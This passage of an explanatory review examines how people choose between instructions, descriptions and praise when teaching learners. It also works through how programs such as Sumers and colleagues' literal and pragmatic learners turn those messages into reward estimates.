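| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 1.29 | −0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The instruction is best for a trip to one or two patches. For three or more, the guide does better to talk about green mushrooms, even though none are in sight.

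When Sumers and colleagues simulated patches with more mushrooms, their ideal guide gave more instructions, because an instruction can always identify the best mushroom, while describing a single color or texture often can't. This result assumes that every instruction is equally easy to give.

### What 99 guides chose

To see whether people behave this way, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people through Prolific and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention tests. Each guide advised 28 tourists, which gave 2,772 messages. The guides saw each tourist's itinerary, which had one visible patch and zero, one or three unknown ones, so H was 1, 2 or 4. They never found out what the tourists picked.

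The guides preferred instructions when H was 1 and descriptions when it was 2 or 4. In total they gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. Their choices changed much more clearly between one patch and two (p < .001) than between two and four (p = .04). According to the paper's main text, 96 of the 99 guides used both types, but a breakdown in the appendix gives 93, with three people who only instructed and three who only described. On either count, nearly everyone did both, though in different proportions, so the mix doesn't come from separate populations of instructors and describers.

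The biggest limit of this experiment is that guides chose their feedback from menus instead of writing it. They clicked "Instruct Them" or "Teach Them", with no button for praise, and then picked from drop-down menus with nine instructions or 16 descriptions. The training screens had explained that tourists would pick at random if the named mushroom was missing, and that teaching gave tourists general information. That comes close to telling people which button suits a long trip. So the experiment shows that people take the horizon into account when told their options and the consequences, but not how often they would think of describing a color in an empty text box.

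People also differed from the model in one respect. The model's guide exaggerates when a bigger number would steer the tourist better, for instance by saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1, but the participants almost always gave the true value. They evidently cared about honesty or accuracy as well as the tourist's basket.

### Teachers who couldn't see the colors

*Show or tell?* is a better guide to how teachers write freely, because its teachers had an ordinary chat window. In the second experiment, Sumers and colleagues hid the objects' features from some teachers. They formed 298 pairs, and 284 finished all ten rounds. They compared written messages with replays under two kinds of rule: a simple one, where a single feature decided an object's value, and a harder one, where a combination of features did. At the end, learners had to give the value of each of the eight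 kinds of object.

Hiding the features left teachers to write about places and particular objects, and it hurt written teaching far more than it hurt teaching by replay (p < .001). All groups of learners eventually worked out most of the simple rule, but pairs who had to rely on words about places scored lower along the way than pairs who used replays. Learners who got only words about places ended up with a much poorer grasp of the harder rule.

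The paper's first experiment, which 208 pairs completed, helps explain why teachers describe when they can. All the teachers could see the features. Words conveyed the rules better than replays did, and the advantage grew as the rules became more complex. A replay contains only examples, so the learner has to guess what they have in common, while a teacher using words can name it.

A forerunner from 2020 shows the change in vocabulary more precisely. It used objects worth between −10 and 10 points, and Sumers and colleagues compared 42 chat teachers who could see colors and shapes with 39 who couldn't. The table gives each kind of word as a share of all the words, leaving out very common ones such as "the":

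| Kind of word | Features visible | Features hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Colors | 13.0% | 1.7% |
| Position and order, such as "bottom" and "first" | 5.3% | 19.2% |
| Numbers | 4.6% | 11.4% |

One teacher who couldn't see the features wrote, "first one was -7, the others were small amounts 2,1,1". This refers to objects the learner had just collected, so it is very detailed evaluative feedback. Another wrote "top left corner is the best", which is closer to an instruction. Hiding the features therefore pushed teachers away from description and toward evaluation and instruction. With the features hidden from their teachers, learners averaged 59 points, the same as people who played with no teacher. Learners whose teachers could see the features averaged 100.

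General praise didn't obviously increase. "Good job" appeared 44 times among the 42 teachers who could see the features. "Good job" and "great job" together appeared 37 times among the 39 who couldn't. The counts are rough, but they don't suggest that teachers who had lost the use of colors fell back on encouragement. Most tried to be specific with whatever they had left. (In the later study, the chat logs did include several teachers who either misunderstood what the learner could see or offered encouragement instead of teaching. Leaving them out didn't change the results.)

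### When an action is hard to name

In the mushroom experiment, giving an instruction took a couple of clicks. In most tasks, though, the teacher has to put the instruction into words, and some actions need many more words than others. Telling a learner which three of five scattered shapes to pick up is harder than saying "Bring me the coal."

More possible actions should then make instructions less attractive, contrary to the simulation, where naming an action took no effort. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study that gives this some support. People could either re-rank a robot's options, which is a kind of judgment, or specify what it should do by slightly improving its movement themselves. They usually preferred re-ranking when there were many possible actions, and improving the movement when the task was complex. Neither option involved language,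 though.

The effort also changes as two people work together. In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction* (2026), instructors guided partners through building the same block towers several times, using fewer words as they went on. In the first repetition, they began block by block and introduced words for the towers only near the end. The share of time they spent on instructions about whole towers, as opposed to single blocks, rose from 11.93% in that repetition to 27.29% in the fourth. Once a pair has a word for a tower, one short command can replace a long series, so the number of instructions could fall even though the instructor is still directing everything the builder does.

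Longer tasks also give people a reason to talk about results or purposes instead of listing actions. For *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked people to watch demonstrations of physical tasks and write the instruction they would give another person. (Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, control robots.) As the tasks grew, people compressed several actions into broader expressions and left more for the reader to work out. One of the paper's illustrations lists every mug, bowl and cup and the bin it belongs in. Another gets the same result with "I want the objects sorted by color", which states a preference. A writer might choose the second only because it is shorter, even if the reader will sort the objects just once. So a description doesn't always mean that the speaker has a long horizon in mind. Compression doesn't always produce descriptions either, since "put the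 yellow mug and bowl in the left bin" groups two actions but is still an instruction.

Description is the easy option only if the feature has a name. A teacher can easily write "pink" but may struggle to name the quality that makes a paragraph read well. The vague feedback in *Feedback by Design* included requests such as "Improve the flow", which are phrased as instructions but give a chatbot little to act on. Some users knew what they wanted but couldn't put it into words. When a conversation went off track, users most often ended it.

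### The learner's record

Researchers noticed long before these studies that people adapt their teaching to the learner. In *How people talk when teaching a robot* (Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues, 2008), people spoke freely to a robotic dinosaur while it chose which toy buildings to knock down. What they said varied with the robot's past performance, and they didn't wait for it to finish before speaking. Kim and colleagues divide the speech into direction before an action, guidance while the robot is showing what it intends to do, and feedback afterwards.

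This division by timing fits the horizon formula well. Before the dinosaur acts, the speaker can still affect the current reward, so it makes sense to say which building to attack. Afterwards that decision is over, and the speaker can only help with later ones.

Thomaz and Breazeal's cake-baking experiment gives another sign that people often used rewards as directions. For eight of the 18 participants, fewer than half of the rewards they attached to objects concerned the object Sophie had used last. When these object rewards seemed to have no effect, many people stopped sending them. A type of message can therefore become rare because the learner doesn't respond to it, even if the teacher would prefer to keep using it.

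In the same experiment, an average of 69.8% of each participant's rewards were positive. Most participants gave mainly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, which makes it harder to attribute the praise to her progress, as Thomaz and Breazeal first did. Some participants said they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and Breazeal also suggest that people may feel bad about criticizing her, or may give up on criticism because she seems to ignore it. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although Thomaz and Breazeal had expected people to tire of giving them. Participants explained that they had come to see that their feedback was helping.

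People don't always teach an agent more when it performs poorly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it put 64 shapes into holes of matching colors, and correct it by pushing the arm. The robot was set to succeed without help in 75% of trials for some people and 25% for others. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the less successful robot (p < .0001) and were more likely to give the more successful one corrections it didn't need (p = .017), the opposite of what the researchers expected.

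This seems to conflict with the colored-shapes game, where teachers went back to explaining after a level with poor scores. But Wang and colleagues told participants that the robot was learning from them when they had in fact programmed its movements in advance. People with the bad robot faced 48 planned failures with no improvement, and may have concluded that correcting it was pointless, just as Sophie's trainers gave up on object rewards. Pushing a robot's arm is also more work than typing "pink squares". So teachers might explain more after a failure if they think the learner is using their feedback, and less if they have stopped believing that. No experiment here has tested this directly for language.

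### Separating the explanations

Several of these explanations predict that imperatives would be rare in the colored-shapes game, so their 6% share is hard to interpret. Teachers wrote after the learner had moved, so only the future reward in the formula counted, and that alone would make imperatives rare. The difficulty of naming particular shapes would also make them rare, even if teachers could write before the learner moved.

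The household conversations have the same problem in reverse, because a short horizon and easy wording both favored the Commanders' instructions.

A modified version of the colored-shapes game could separate the two explanations. If each shape had a visible number, teachers could easily write "take 3, 4 and 5". If imperatives stayed rare in messages written after the round but became common in those written before it, the horizon would be the better explanation. If numbering the shapes increased imperatives even in comments on finished rounds, the wording must have mattered.

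The horizon could also explain part of the drift from describing to praising. The learner has nine decisions left after the first level of the game but only one after the ninth, so a careful explanation becomes less and less useful. A teacher might write "nice" near the end simply because few decisions remain to be improved. A competing explanation is scaffolding, in which teachers withdraw support because the learner is doing well. The sixth level favors scaffolding, since teachers returned to description when only four decisions remained, one fewer than after the fifth. A shrinking horizon alone would have led to less description, so the learner's poor results, or whatever caused them, must have had some influence.

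What the teacher can see is the explanation with the strongest experimental support of the four, because Sumers and colleagues varied what teachers could see and let them write freely. But it mainly determines which messages are possible. Teachers in the colored-shapes corpus could see the features in every round, so this explanation can't account for why the same person described in one round and praised in the next.

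None of this explains praise very well. The mushroom model has no message that judges past behavior, and "good job" would be a poor choice in it anyway, since it names neither an action nor a feature. Praise can't only confirm that the learner is on the right track, because Sophie's trainers gave it from the start. They probably meant some of it as encouragement.

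## Turning each type into an estimate of reward

A program that learns from people's messages has to turn each one into numbers. Sumers and colleagues built three programs to take the learner's place in the colored-shapes game. The simplest, the "literal" learner, takes messages at face value and applies a different rule to each type of feedback. Its formulas are short enough to work through by hand.

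### Scoring the wording

The literal learner splits a message at its punctuation and gives each piece a sentiment score, which measures how positive or negative the wording is. The scores come from *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014), a program designed mainly for social media posts. Its dictionary has about 7,500 words, abbreviations and emoticons. Ten people rated each entry out of context on a scale from −4 to 4, and its score is the average rating, such as 0.9 for "okay", 1.9 for "good", 3.1 for "great" and −2.5 for "horrible".

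Rules then adjust these ratings to fit the sentence. The arithmetic is in the code that Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, published for a later version. A negation such as "not" multiplies a word's rating by −0.74. The program adds up the adjusted ratings to get a total x, then converts it to a number between −1 and 1:

x / √(x² + 15)

Sumers and colleagues multiply the result by 30. They chose 30 by grid search, trying many values and keeping the one that worked best.

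For "Not a good move", x is 1.9 × −0.74, or about −1.41. The formula turns this into −0.34, and multiplying by 30 gives −10, the score printed in the paper. "Good job" scores about 13 and "Great job" about 19. "Good job!" would score almost 15, because VADER counts exclamation marks as emphasis, but splitting the message at the exclamation mark would normally remove the mark before VADER scores the text.

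These numbers measure word choice, not points in the game. If one teacher writes "great" where another would write "good", the learner gets a score about 40% higher for the same result. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues more broadly that converting mixed comments to single numbers can be unclear or arbitrary. It adds that positive feedback is much easier to earn on simple problems than on hard ones, so the same number can mean different things on different tasks.

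### Finding what the score is about

To use a score of 13, the learner must identify what the score applies to. The classifier that produced the published frequencies assigns each piece of text to one of the three types, and the type determines the *target features*, written f. The list f has one entry per feature, showing how much the text concerns that feature.

| Type | Target features f | In the game |
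|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Feature counts over the trajectory just completed | The objects the robot collected |
| Imperative | Feature counts over the actions the words refer to | All the objects in the corner the teacher names |
| Descriptive | 1 for each feature mentioned, 0 for the rest | The colors and shapes the teacher names |

Once the classifier has recognized a message as praise or criticism, the rule for evaluative feedback doesn't use the words, only a record of what the robot picked up. The other two rules use regular expressions, which are search patterns for text. One set finds references to corners, and another finds colors and shapes, including their synonyms. These patterns are enough for a game with four corners and nine kinds of object, but Sumers and colleagues point out that linking words to actions in complex settings is an open research problem.

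The learner then *normalizes* f, dividing every entry by the total so that the entries add up to 1. If the robot collected two pink squares and a yellow circle, the counts (2, 1) become (2/3, 1/3). Sumers and colleagues do this to give all the types equal weight. Otherwise a comment on five objects would have larger entries than a comment on one color.

Normalizing also makes the score describe the average object collected rather than the total, although the teacher was looking at the total. Praise for one pink square then counts as the same evidence as praise for four.

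### The regression update

The learner treats each score as a noisy measurement of the teacher's preferences:

sentiment ~ N(f · w, σ²)

Here w is the list of weights the learner is trying to find, and f · w is the value those weights give to the target of the remark. N is a normal distribution, or bell curve, so the score should fall near f · w, with a spread set by the variance σ². Sumers and colleagues again used grid search to set σ² to 0.5. This is a standard deviation of about 0.7 on a scale from −30 to 30, so the learner takes the scores almost literally.

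Before the first message, the learner's estimate of each weight is 0, with a variance of 25. The standard deviation is 5, so each weight has about a 95% chance of lying between −10 and 10, the range of values that players saw during practice.

The learner stores its best guesses in a list μ and its uncertainty in a table Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each weight, and the other entries show how the errors in different weights are related. After a remark with sentiment ζ and target features f, Bayesian linear regression changes both:

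k = Σf / (f · Σf + σ²)

new μ = μ + k × (ζ − f · μ)

new Σ = Σ − k(Σf)ᵀ

The surprise, ζ − f · μ, is the score the teacher gave minus the score the learner expected. The list k determines how much of the surprise goes to each weight, with the most going to features that are prominent in f and still uncertain. In the last line, the small T means the list is written as a row, so multiplying it by k produces a table. The variances shrink after each remark, whatever its score.

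To choose its next move, the learner draws one set of weights at random from its current beliefs and picks the best available objects for those weights. The draws vary only for features whose value is uncertain, so some will make such a feature look valuable, and the learner will occasionally try it.

### The same score under three rules

Suppose feature A is being a pink square and feature B is being a yellow circle. The robot has just collected two pink squares and one yellow circle. The teacher writes "Good job", and the score is +15.

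The target features are (2/3, 1/3). Since both variances are 25, Σf is (16.67, 8.33) and f · Σf is 13.89. Adding σ² gives 14.39, and dividing Σf by this gives a k of (1.16, 0.58). The learner expected 0 and got 15, so the new weights are about 17.4 for pink squares and 8.7 for yellow circles.

The next table shows the effect the same score would have under the other two rules. The imperative example assumes that the top left corner held one pink square and four yellow circles.

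| How the learner reads the remark | f | Pink square | Yellow circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative: the haul was good | (2/3, 1/3) | 17.4 | 8.7 |
| Descriptive: pink squares are good | (1, 0) | 14.7 | 0 |
| Imperative: top left was good | (1/5, 4/5) | 4.3 | 17.1 |

The score is the same in every row, so the credit assigned depends only on how the message is classified. Some messages could fit more than one type. "Nice pink squares" could be praise for the round or a statement about pink squares. If yellow circles are worth −5 points, the descriptive reading leaves their estimated reward at 0, while the evaluative reading puts it at 8.7 and makes the robot more likely to collect them.

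The learner is less certain about the 8.7 for yellow circles than about its estimate for pink squares. After the praise, the variance is 5.7 for pink squares but still 20.2 for yellow circles. The errors in the two estimates are also linked. The learner is fairly sure of the haul's average value but much less sure how to divide it between the two shapes, so if yellow circles turn out to be worth less, pink squares must be worth more.

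A later description can therefore correct the earlier mistake. Suppose the teacher next writes "I think Yellow is bad", which scores −16 in the paper, and yellow circles are the only yellow objects so far. Their weight falls from 8.7 to −15.4, and the weight for pink squares rises from 17.4 to 28.9, although the teacher didn't mention them. The order is now right, but the weights are too large, since no object in the game is worth more than 10 points. This does little harm to the robot's choices, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which haul is best.

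Vague praise can move the estimates almost as much as a precise description. If the robot collects five different kinds of object and hears "Good job" with a score of +15, each of the five weights rises to 13.6, compared with 14.7 for a single feature the teacher names. But the variances stay above 20 after the praise, while the named feature's variance falls to about 0.5. Praise doesn't show which of the five was good. *QuickLAP* notes a similar problem with pushing a robot's arm, which often affects several features at once.

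Sumers and colleagues tested the literal learner as a whole, with live teachers and on messages from the human pairs. Their results show how well the steps work together, but not how many points the learner loses to each kind of misreading. The calculations in this section follow from the formulas, and the evidence about improvement comes from other tasks.

### Naming something without praising it

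"Pink circles" contains no word that VADER rates, so its score is 0. A human reader would take it as advice to collect pink circles, and Sumers and colleagues agree that such messages implied approval. The literal learner, however, treats the score of 0 as a measurement of what pink circles are worth. Its estimate was already 0 and stays there, but the variance falls from 25 to about 0.49, so the learner now gives little probability to values far from 0.

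This changes the robot's behavior because it chooses using random draws. The message cut the chance that a draw would make pink circles worth more than 2 points from about 34% to about 0.2%. By recommending pink circles, the teacher made the robot less likely to try them than if it had received no message.

A clearer message only partly corrects the error caused by the neutral one. "Pink circles are good" scores about 13, and would raise the weight for pink circles to almost 13 if it were the learner's first message about them. After the neutral message, it raises the weight only to 6.5, because the learner averages the new score with the earlier zero, treating both as equally reliable.

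These figures apply when being a pink circle is a single feature. If "pink" and "circle" are separate features, the variance of each falls only to about 13, but the learner becomes just as sure that their average is 0.

Irrelevant remarks cause similar trouble, because the classifier has to give every piece of text one of the three labels. Suppose the learner has received one clear description of pink squares, estimates their value at 14.7, and has just collected only pink squares. If the teacher then writes "two more levels to go" and the classifier labels this evaluative, the learner treats it as a rating of 0 for what it collected and lowers its estimate for pink squares to 7.4.

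Sumers and colleagues noticed the problem with neutral mentions, and their second learner treats them as approval by default.

### What a comma can do

Splitting a message at its punctuation helps when each piece has its own subject. VADER also has a rule for "but": it halves the ratings of the words before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5, on the assumption that the second half of such a sentence matters more. This suits a program that wants one overall score for a restaurant review. A learner that needs a separate score for each feature can get a strange result if the teacher leaves out a comma:

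| Message | Score | Pink | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pink is great, but yellow is horrible" | 18.7 for pink, −20.9 for yellow | 18.4 | −20.5 |
| "Pink is great but yellow is horrible" | −14.8 for both together | −14.2 | −14.2 |

The messages are invented, and the calculation treats each color as one feature. Without the comma, the learner estimates that pink is as bad as yellow, even though the sentence means that pink is great.

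Adding punctuation can also cause errors, because the meaning of a piece of text may depend on the words around it. In "Pink squares, pink circles are good", the first two words become a separate neutral remark, so the learner estimates that pink squares are worth nothing.

The same difficulty arises with the message Sumers and colleagues use to illustrate their method, "pink is good, but go for the squares next time!" The first piece scores about 13. The second scores 0 because "go for" isn't in the dictionary as praise, and it is no longer connected to pink. Suppose each of the nine kinds of object has its own weight, a color or shape word spreads its score over three of them, and the classifier labels both pieces descriptive. After the first piece, all pink objects are worth 12.5. After the second, pink squares drop to 9.5, while pink circles and pink triangles rise to 13.8. The learner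 now ranks pink squares last among the pink objects, although the teacher wanted them most.

Language models can now split messages by meaning. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) gives a model the original task, its earlier response and the user's feedback, and prompts it to split the feedback into self-contained parts. The method then interprets each part in relation to the task. If the feedback contains no such part, the method extracts nothing, which avoids forcing an irrelevant remark into one of three types. Turning a well-separated remark into a number is still a problem.

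### Praise for getting better

The evaluative rule assumes that praise measures the value of what the learner did. In the virtual dog experiment, the same step drew mild praise or criticism depending on the dog's earlier behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the *advantage function*:

advantage = value of this action − value of the learner's usual behavior

More exactly, both values include the rewards the learner can expect later if it keeps acting as it does now, so a mediocre action has a positive advantage for a poor learner and a negative one for a good learner.

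If teachers in a game like the colored-shapes one praised in this way, the regression could rank objects in the wrong order. Suppose the robot has been collecting objects worth −6 each and then collects some worth −1, so the teacher writes "Good job". Later, the robot has been collecting objects worth 7 each and then collects some worth 3, so the teacher writes "Not a good move". The literal learner then estimates that the objects worth −1 are worth about 13 and that the objects worth 3 are worth about −10.

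The advantage also shrinks to zero as the learner adopts a good action, because the action becomes its usual behavior. A teacher whose feedback tracks the advantage would therefore praise a good habit less and less. MacGlashan and colleagues report that, in one case on a physical robot, this decline made TAMER unlearn what it had learned, because TAMER relies on a good action continuing to earn the same feedback.

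The teachers in the colored-shapes corpus may not have behaved like this, because their evaluative feedback became more common as the learners improved, whereas tapering would have made it rarer. But the frequencies don't show how warm the praise was. The dog's trainers used a slider instead of words, so we can't learn from their ratings how often "good job" means "better than last time".

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, agrees that such feedback is better represented as an advantage than as a reward. It suggests only that the same may apply to other signals defined relative to the learner's current behavior. "Top left would have been better" would be a good candidate, because it compares one corner with the learner's choice.

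Praise for effort raises a different problem. A teacher might write "good try" to a robot that was clearly heading for pink squares but ran out of time next to a yellow circle. The literal learner would credit the yellow circle, because that is what the robot collected. In a footnote, Sumers and colleagues suggest that the teacher may instead be commenting on the preferences that the learner's behavior seems to reveal. Under that theory, the learner would credit pink squares, but it would have to infer how its behavior looked to the teacher.

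### Better than which corners?

The paper scores "Top left would have been better" at +17, and the literal learner treats this score as a measurement of the average value of the objects in the top left. But the sentence only compares the top left with what the robot collected. If the robot had collected objects worth −8, a corner full of objects worth −3 would also have been better.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a way to treat such a remark as a choice. The person picks one option from a set, and options with higher rewards are exponentially more likely:

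probability of an option = exp(β × its reward) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. Suppose the average objects in the four corners are worth −3, −4, −6 and −8, and β is 1. The teacher names the first corner with probability 0.70. If every corner were worth 10 more, making them 7, 6, 4 and 2, the probability would still be 0.70, because an amount added to every option cancels out of the formula. Naming a corner therefore shows only how it compares with the others, not whether its contents are good in themselves. The literal learner would arrive at about +17 in both cases.

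The choice model requires the set of options the teacher chose from. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* warns that if the learner can't observe this set, guessing it may make the learner's conclusions worse. In the colored-shapes game, the teacher might be comparing the top left with the other three corners, with the corner the robot visited, or with all 124 possible hauls.

The imperative rule also handles the last possibility poorly. A teacher who names a corner presumably has its best objects in mind, but the rule adds up the features of all five objects there. If the top left held four pink squares and one yellow circle, a score of +17 would raise the estimated reward for yellow circles by 4.9 points, even if the teacher wanted the robot to leave the circle alone.

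Lin and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in flight booking. A customer who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue, or may just be using the name to identify the flight. If a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight" and it happens to be expensive, a program that looks only at the chosen flight's features could also conclude that the customer likes high prices. The wording provides extra evidence, because the customer chose to mention the airline and not the price.

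An instruction can also be useful even if it gives no information about weights. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, call an instruction a partial policy because it gives the right action in some situations but not others. Their simulations compared a listener that took instructions literally with one that also inferred weights from them. The second listener did worse than the first when it assumed that the speaker was considering later choices but the speaker was considering only the present one.

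### Advice that isn't about value

The literal learner stores what it learns only as a list of weights. That suits the colored-shapes game, where the only unknown is what the objects are worth, but much of the advice in the video games wouldn't fit in such a list.

The warning about George reads, "Beware, the yellow square can go through walls." Nobody ran the literal learner on these messages, but its rules suggest a likely result. It would split the message at the comma, separating "Beware" from the yellow square. The second part names an object but has no obvious sentiment word, so the learner would become confident that yellow squares are worth nothing, even though the writer was explaining why this one is dangerous. It also couldn't record that the square can go through walls, which a player needs to know to plan an escape.

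Some statements about how the world works would still be useful if reduced to rough values. "You die if you touch one of the moving squares" presumably has a negative score, so a learner with a feature for moving squares would avoid them. This helps until the player needs to stand next to a monster to destroy it. The sentence specifies that the danger comes from touching the squares, but a single negative weight only teaches the learner to stay away from them.

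Advice about strategy is even harder to turn into an estimate of reward. In Zelda, the door is useful only once the player has the key. A programmer could add a feature for being at the door with the key, just as the household robot needed a feature for being in the kitchen with its owner, but would have to think of it in advance. "Be careful not to box yourself in" would need features for a large number of ways to get stuck. Being boxed in is bad only because of what the player can no longer do, which depends on the rules of the game.

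The same difficulty arises with preferences if the teacher mentions a property that isn't on the list. If the literal learner had features only for colors and shapes, it couldn't update the right weight after hearing "I prefer the hollow ones." *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* identifies this as a general limit of rewards that are weighted sums, since the method requires the relevant features to be known before the robot starts work. The paper proposes using spoken or written corrections to decide which features matter, and demonstrations to find their weights.

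Sumers and colleagues expected to extend their approach to tasks in which people teach both rewards and how actions change the world. The learner would then need a second set of beliefs, about what happens when it acts, and a way to decide which set to update from each sentence.

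## Other ways to interpret a mixture, and what they learned

The literal learner interprets the recommendation "pink circles" as a report that pink circles are worth nothing. One fix is to keep the learner's formulas and add assumptions about what people usually mean. Researchers have also trained a network to infer the meaning by itself, and built listeners that work out why a person chose one message over another.

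### Two added rules

Sumers and colleagues added two rules to the literal learner and called the result the "pragmatic" learner. *Pragmatic inference* means drawing conclusions from what a speaker chose to say or leave out, beyond the literal meaning. Both rules come from principles of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975.

Grice observed that speakers tend to say no more than they need to. A teacher who writes "pink circles" leaves out "are good" because the learner can fill it in. So whenever VADER finds no sentiment in a remark, the pragmatic learner scores it +15, slightly more than the score for "good". The estimate for pink circles then rises to 14.7 instead of staying at 0.

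Grice also observed that speakers mention what is relevant. If a teacher talks about pink objects, other objects probably aren't worth going for. So after each ordinary update, the pragmatic learner makes a second one, with a score of −30, for all the features that the remark didn't concern.

The message "pink is good, but go for the squares next time!" shows what the rules do. These are the estimates for the nine kinds of object, calculated from the formulas:

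| Kind of object | Literal learner | With the +15 rule | With both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink squares | 9.5 | 20.2 | 25.6 |
| Pink circles and triangles | 13.8 | 8.9 | 7.1 |
| Blue and yellow squares | −4.3 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | −11.1 |

The +15 rule puts pink squares first, as the teacher wanted. But it also raises blue and yellow squares above pink circles, even though a square in the negative color is among the worst objects in the game. The −30 rule nearly cancels that advantage and pushes down everything the teacher didn't mention.

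The last column assumes that each unmentioned feature enters the −30 update at full weight. The learner normalizes its other lists of features, but the paper doesn't specify whether it normalizes this one too. This matters for criticism. After "I think Yellow is bad", yellow objects are worth about −15. At full weight, the −30 update lowers the other six kinds, including pink, to −5, so yellow objects are still the worst. With normalizing, it would lower the other six to about −27, and the robot would head for the yellow ones. Sumers and colleagues describe the effect as a gradual decay, which fits the full-weight version better.

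The +15 rule assumes that teachers usually approve of what they mention. If the classifier labels "two more levels to go" as evaluative, the rule treats it as praise for whatever the robot has just collected. It also treats a warning as a recommendation if the warning contains no word that VADER rates. The assumption suits this corpus, where most rounds ended with a gain and teachers rarely described what was bad. It would work less well for a household robot whose owner spoke mostly to complain.

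### A network that had no type labels

Sumers and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict the teacher's preferences from a message and the robot's behavior, without a sentiment dictionary, search patterns or a classifier.

The network represents each word as 30 numbers and averages them over the message. Nine more numbers count how many objects of each kind the robot collected. These 39 numbers feed into a layer of 128 units, and the network outputs nine values, one for each kind of object. Apart from the word representations, it has only about 6,300 parameters. During training, Sumers and colleagues compared its output with the reward function they had assigned to the teacher.

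They had 388 suitable episodes, which is very few for this kind of training. So they made about 14,000 examples by rewriting each episode for all 36 reward functions, changing the color and shape words in the message and the objects in the robot's haul to match. They always tested the network on teachers and reward functions it had not seen in training. To learn from several messages in a row, the network treated each of its predictions as a noisy measurement and combined the predictions much as the literal learner does.

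The network was given no information about types of feedback, but it learned to treat two of them differently. When a message contained typical words for features, the network's predictions depended on those words and not on what the robot had collected. When a message contained praise or criticism, the network assigned the credit or blame to the objects the robot had collected. This is good evidence that the difference between evaluative and descriptive feedback exists in the messages themselves, and isn't just a scheme borrowed from education research.

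The network failed on descriptions with negative sentiment, such as "I think Yellow is bad." Sumers and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of such descriptions and expect more data to help. Color words nearly always appeared in recommendations, so the network had few chances to learn that "bad" reverses their meaning.

More data wouldn't fix every problem, because averaging the words discards their order. "Pink is good but yellow is bad" and "yellow is good but pink is bad" contain the same words, so the network receives the same input for both. The input also leaves out the corners the robot didn't visit, so when a teacher writes "Top left would have been better", the network has no information about what was there.

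### Live teachers and recorded ones

To compare the three programs, Sumers and colleagues recruited 148 more people through Prolific. Each taught one program for ten levels. The researchers also replayed messages from the original human pairs to the programs. The scores are average percentages of the highest possible score:

| Learner | Recorded messages | Live teachers | Number of live teachers |
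|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 46 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 | 47 |
| Network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 55 |
| Human | — | 44.3 | 104 |

In a statistical model that combined the live and recorded results, the pragmatic learner, with its two added rules, scored an estimated 7.8 points above the literal learner, with an interval from 2.7 to 12.9. The network scored an estimated 3.8 points below the literal learner, but the interval ran from 11.8 below to 4.3 above, so either could be better. With live teachers, these two were practically tied.

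The pragmatic learner came within 1.5 points of the human learners. The humans had the advantage of seeing their scores, while the programs had only the teacher's words.

The programs also had an advantage, because they chose the exact set of objects to collect, whereas a person had to steer between unwanted objects in eight seconds. The human pairs came from a different recruitment website, and the statistical comparison covered only the programs. The pragmatic learner played about as well as people did under somewhat different conditions, but this doesn't show that it understood the messages as well as they did.

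All three programs scored higher with live teachers than with recorded messages, though the overall difference wasn't significant in the statistical model (p = .94). The benefit of live teaching grew over the ten levels (p = .02). Sumers and colleagues attribute this to live teachers' ability to respond to what the learner has just done. In the recordings, a teacher whose human learner was doing well moves on to praise, even if the program receiving the messages still needs an explanation.

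### What each type taught

The same paper includes a test of how much the programs could learn from each type of feedback. Sumers and colleagues drew a message at random from the corpus, along with the behavior it commented on, and let a program update its estimates. The program then played 100 new levels. They repeated this for ten messages in a row, using either the whole corpus or only one type, and averaged the scores:

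| Learner | Whole corpus | Evaluative only | Descriptive only | Imperative only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| Pragmatic | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 | 31.7 |
| Network | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 | Not reported |

For the literal learner, descriptions were hardly more useful than praise and criticism. With the two added rules, descriptions became the most useful type by almost eight points. The messages were the same, so the value of a description depended on how the learner interpreted it. In many descriptions, the teacher presumably named a feature without saying whether it was good, and the literal learner treated those descriptions as neutral.

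The rules improved the score for imperatives by 15 points, nearly doubling it, but imperatives were still the least useful type. One likely reason is that the learner credits every object in the named corner. The new levels also had different objects in their corners, so an instruction could help only through what it revealed about the features. The low score therefore doesn't mean that imperatives are a poor way to teach.

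The network did better than the pragmatic learner on evaluative feedback and worse on descriptive feedback. It may have done well with praise because all 36 reward functions use color and shape in the same way, and it was trained on many examples of this pattern. If a teacher praised a haul of pink squares, the network could infer that pink circles were probably good too. The literal learner has no information about this pattern. The reward functions in the test were new but followed the same pattern, so the network's advantage might disappear in a game where preferences had a different structure.

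Oddly, the network learned less from the whole corpus than from either of the two common types alone. Imperatives were too rare in the corpus to easily explain this. Blank messages may have contributed, because a random draw from the whole corpus, unlike a draw of evaluative messages, can include an episode in which the teacher wrote nothing.

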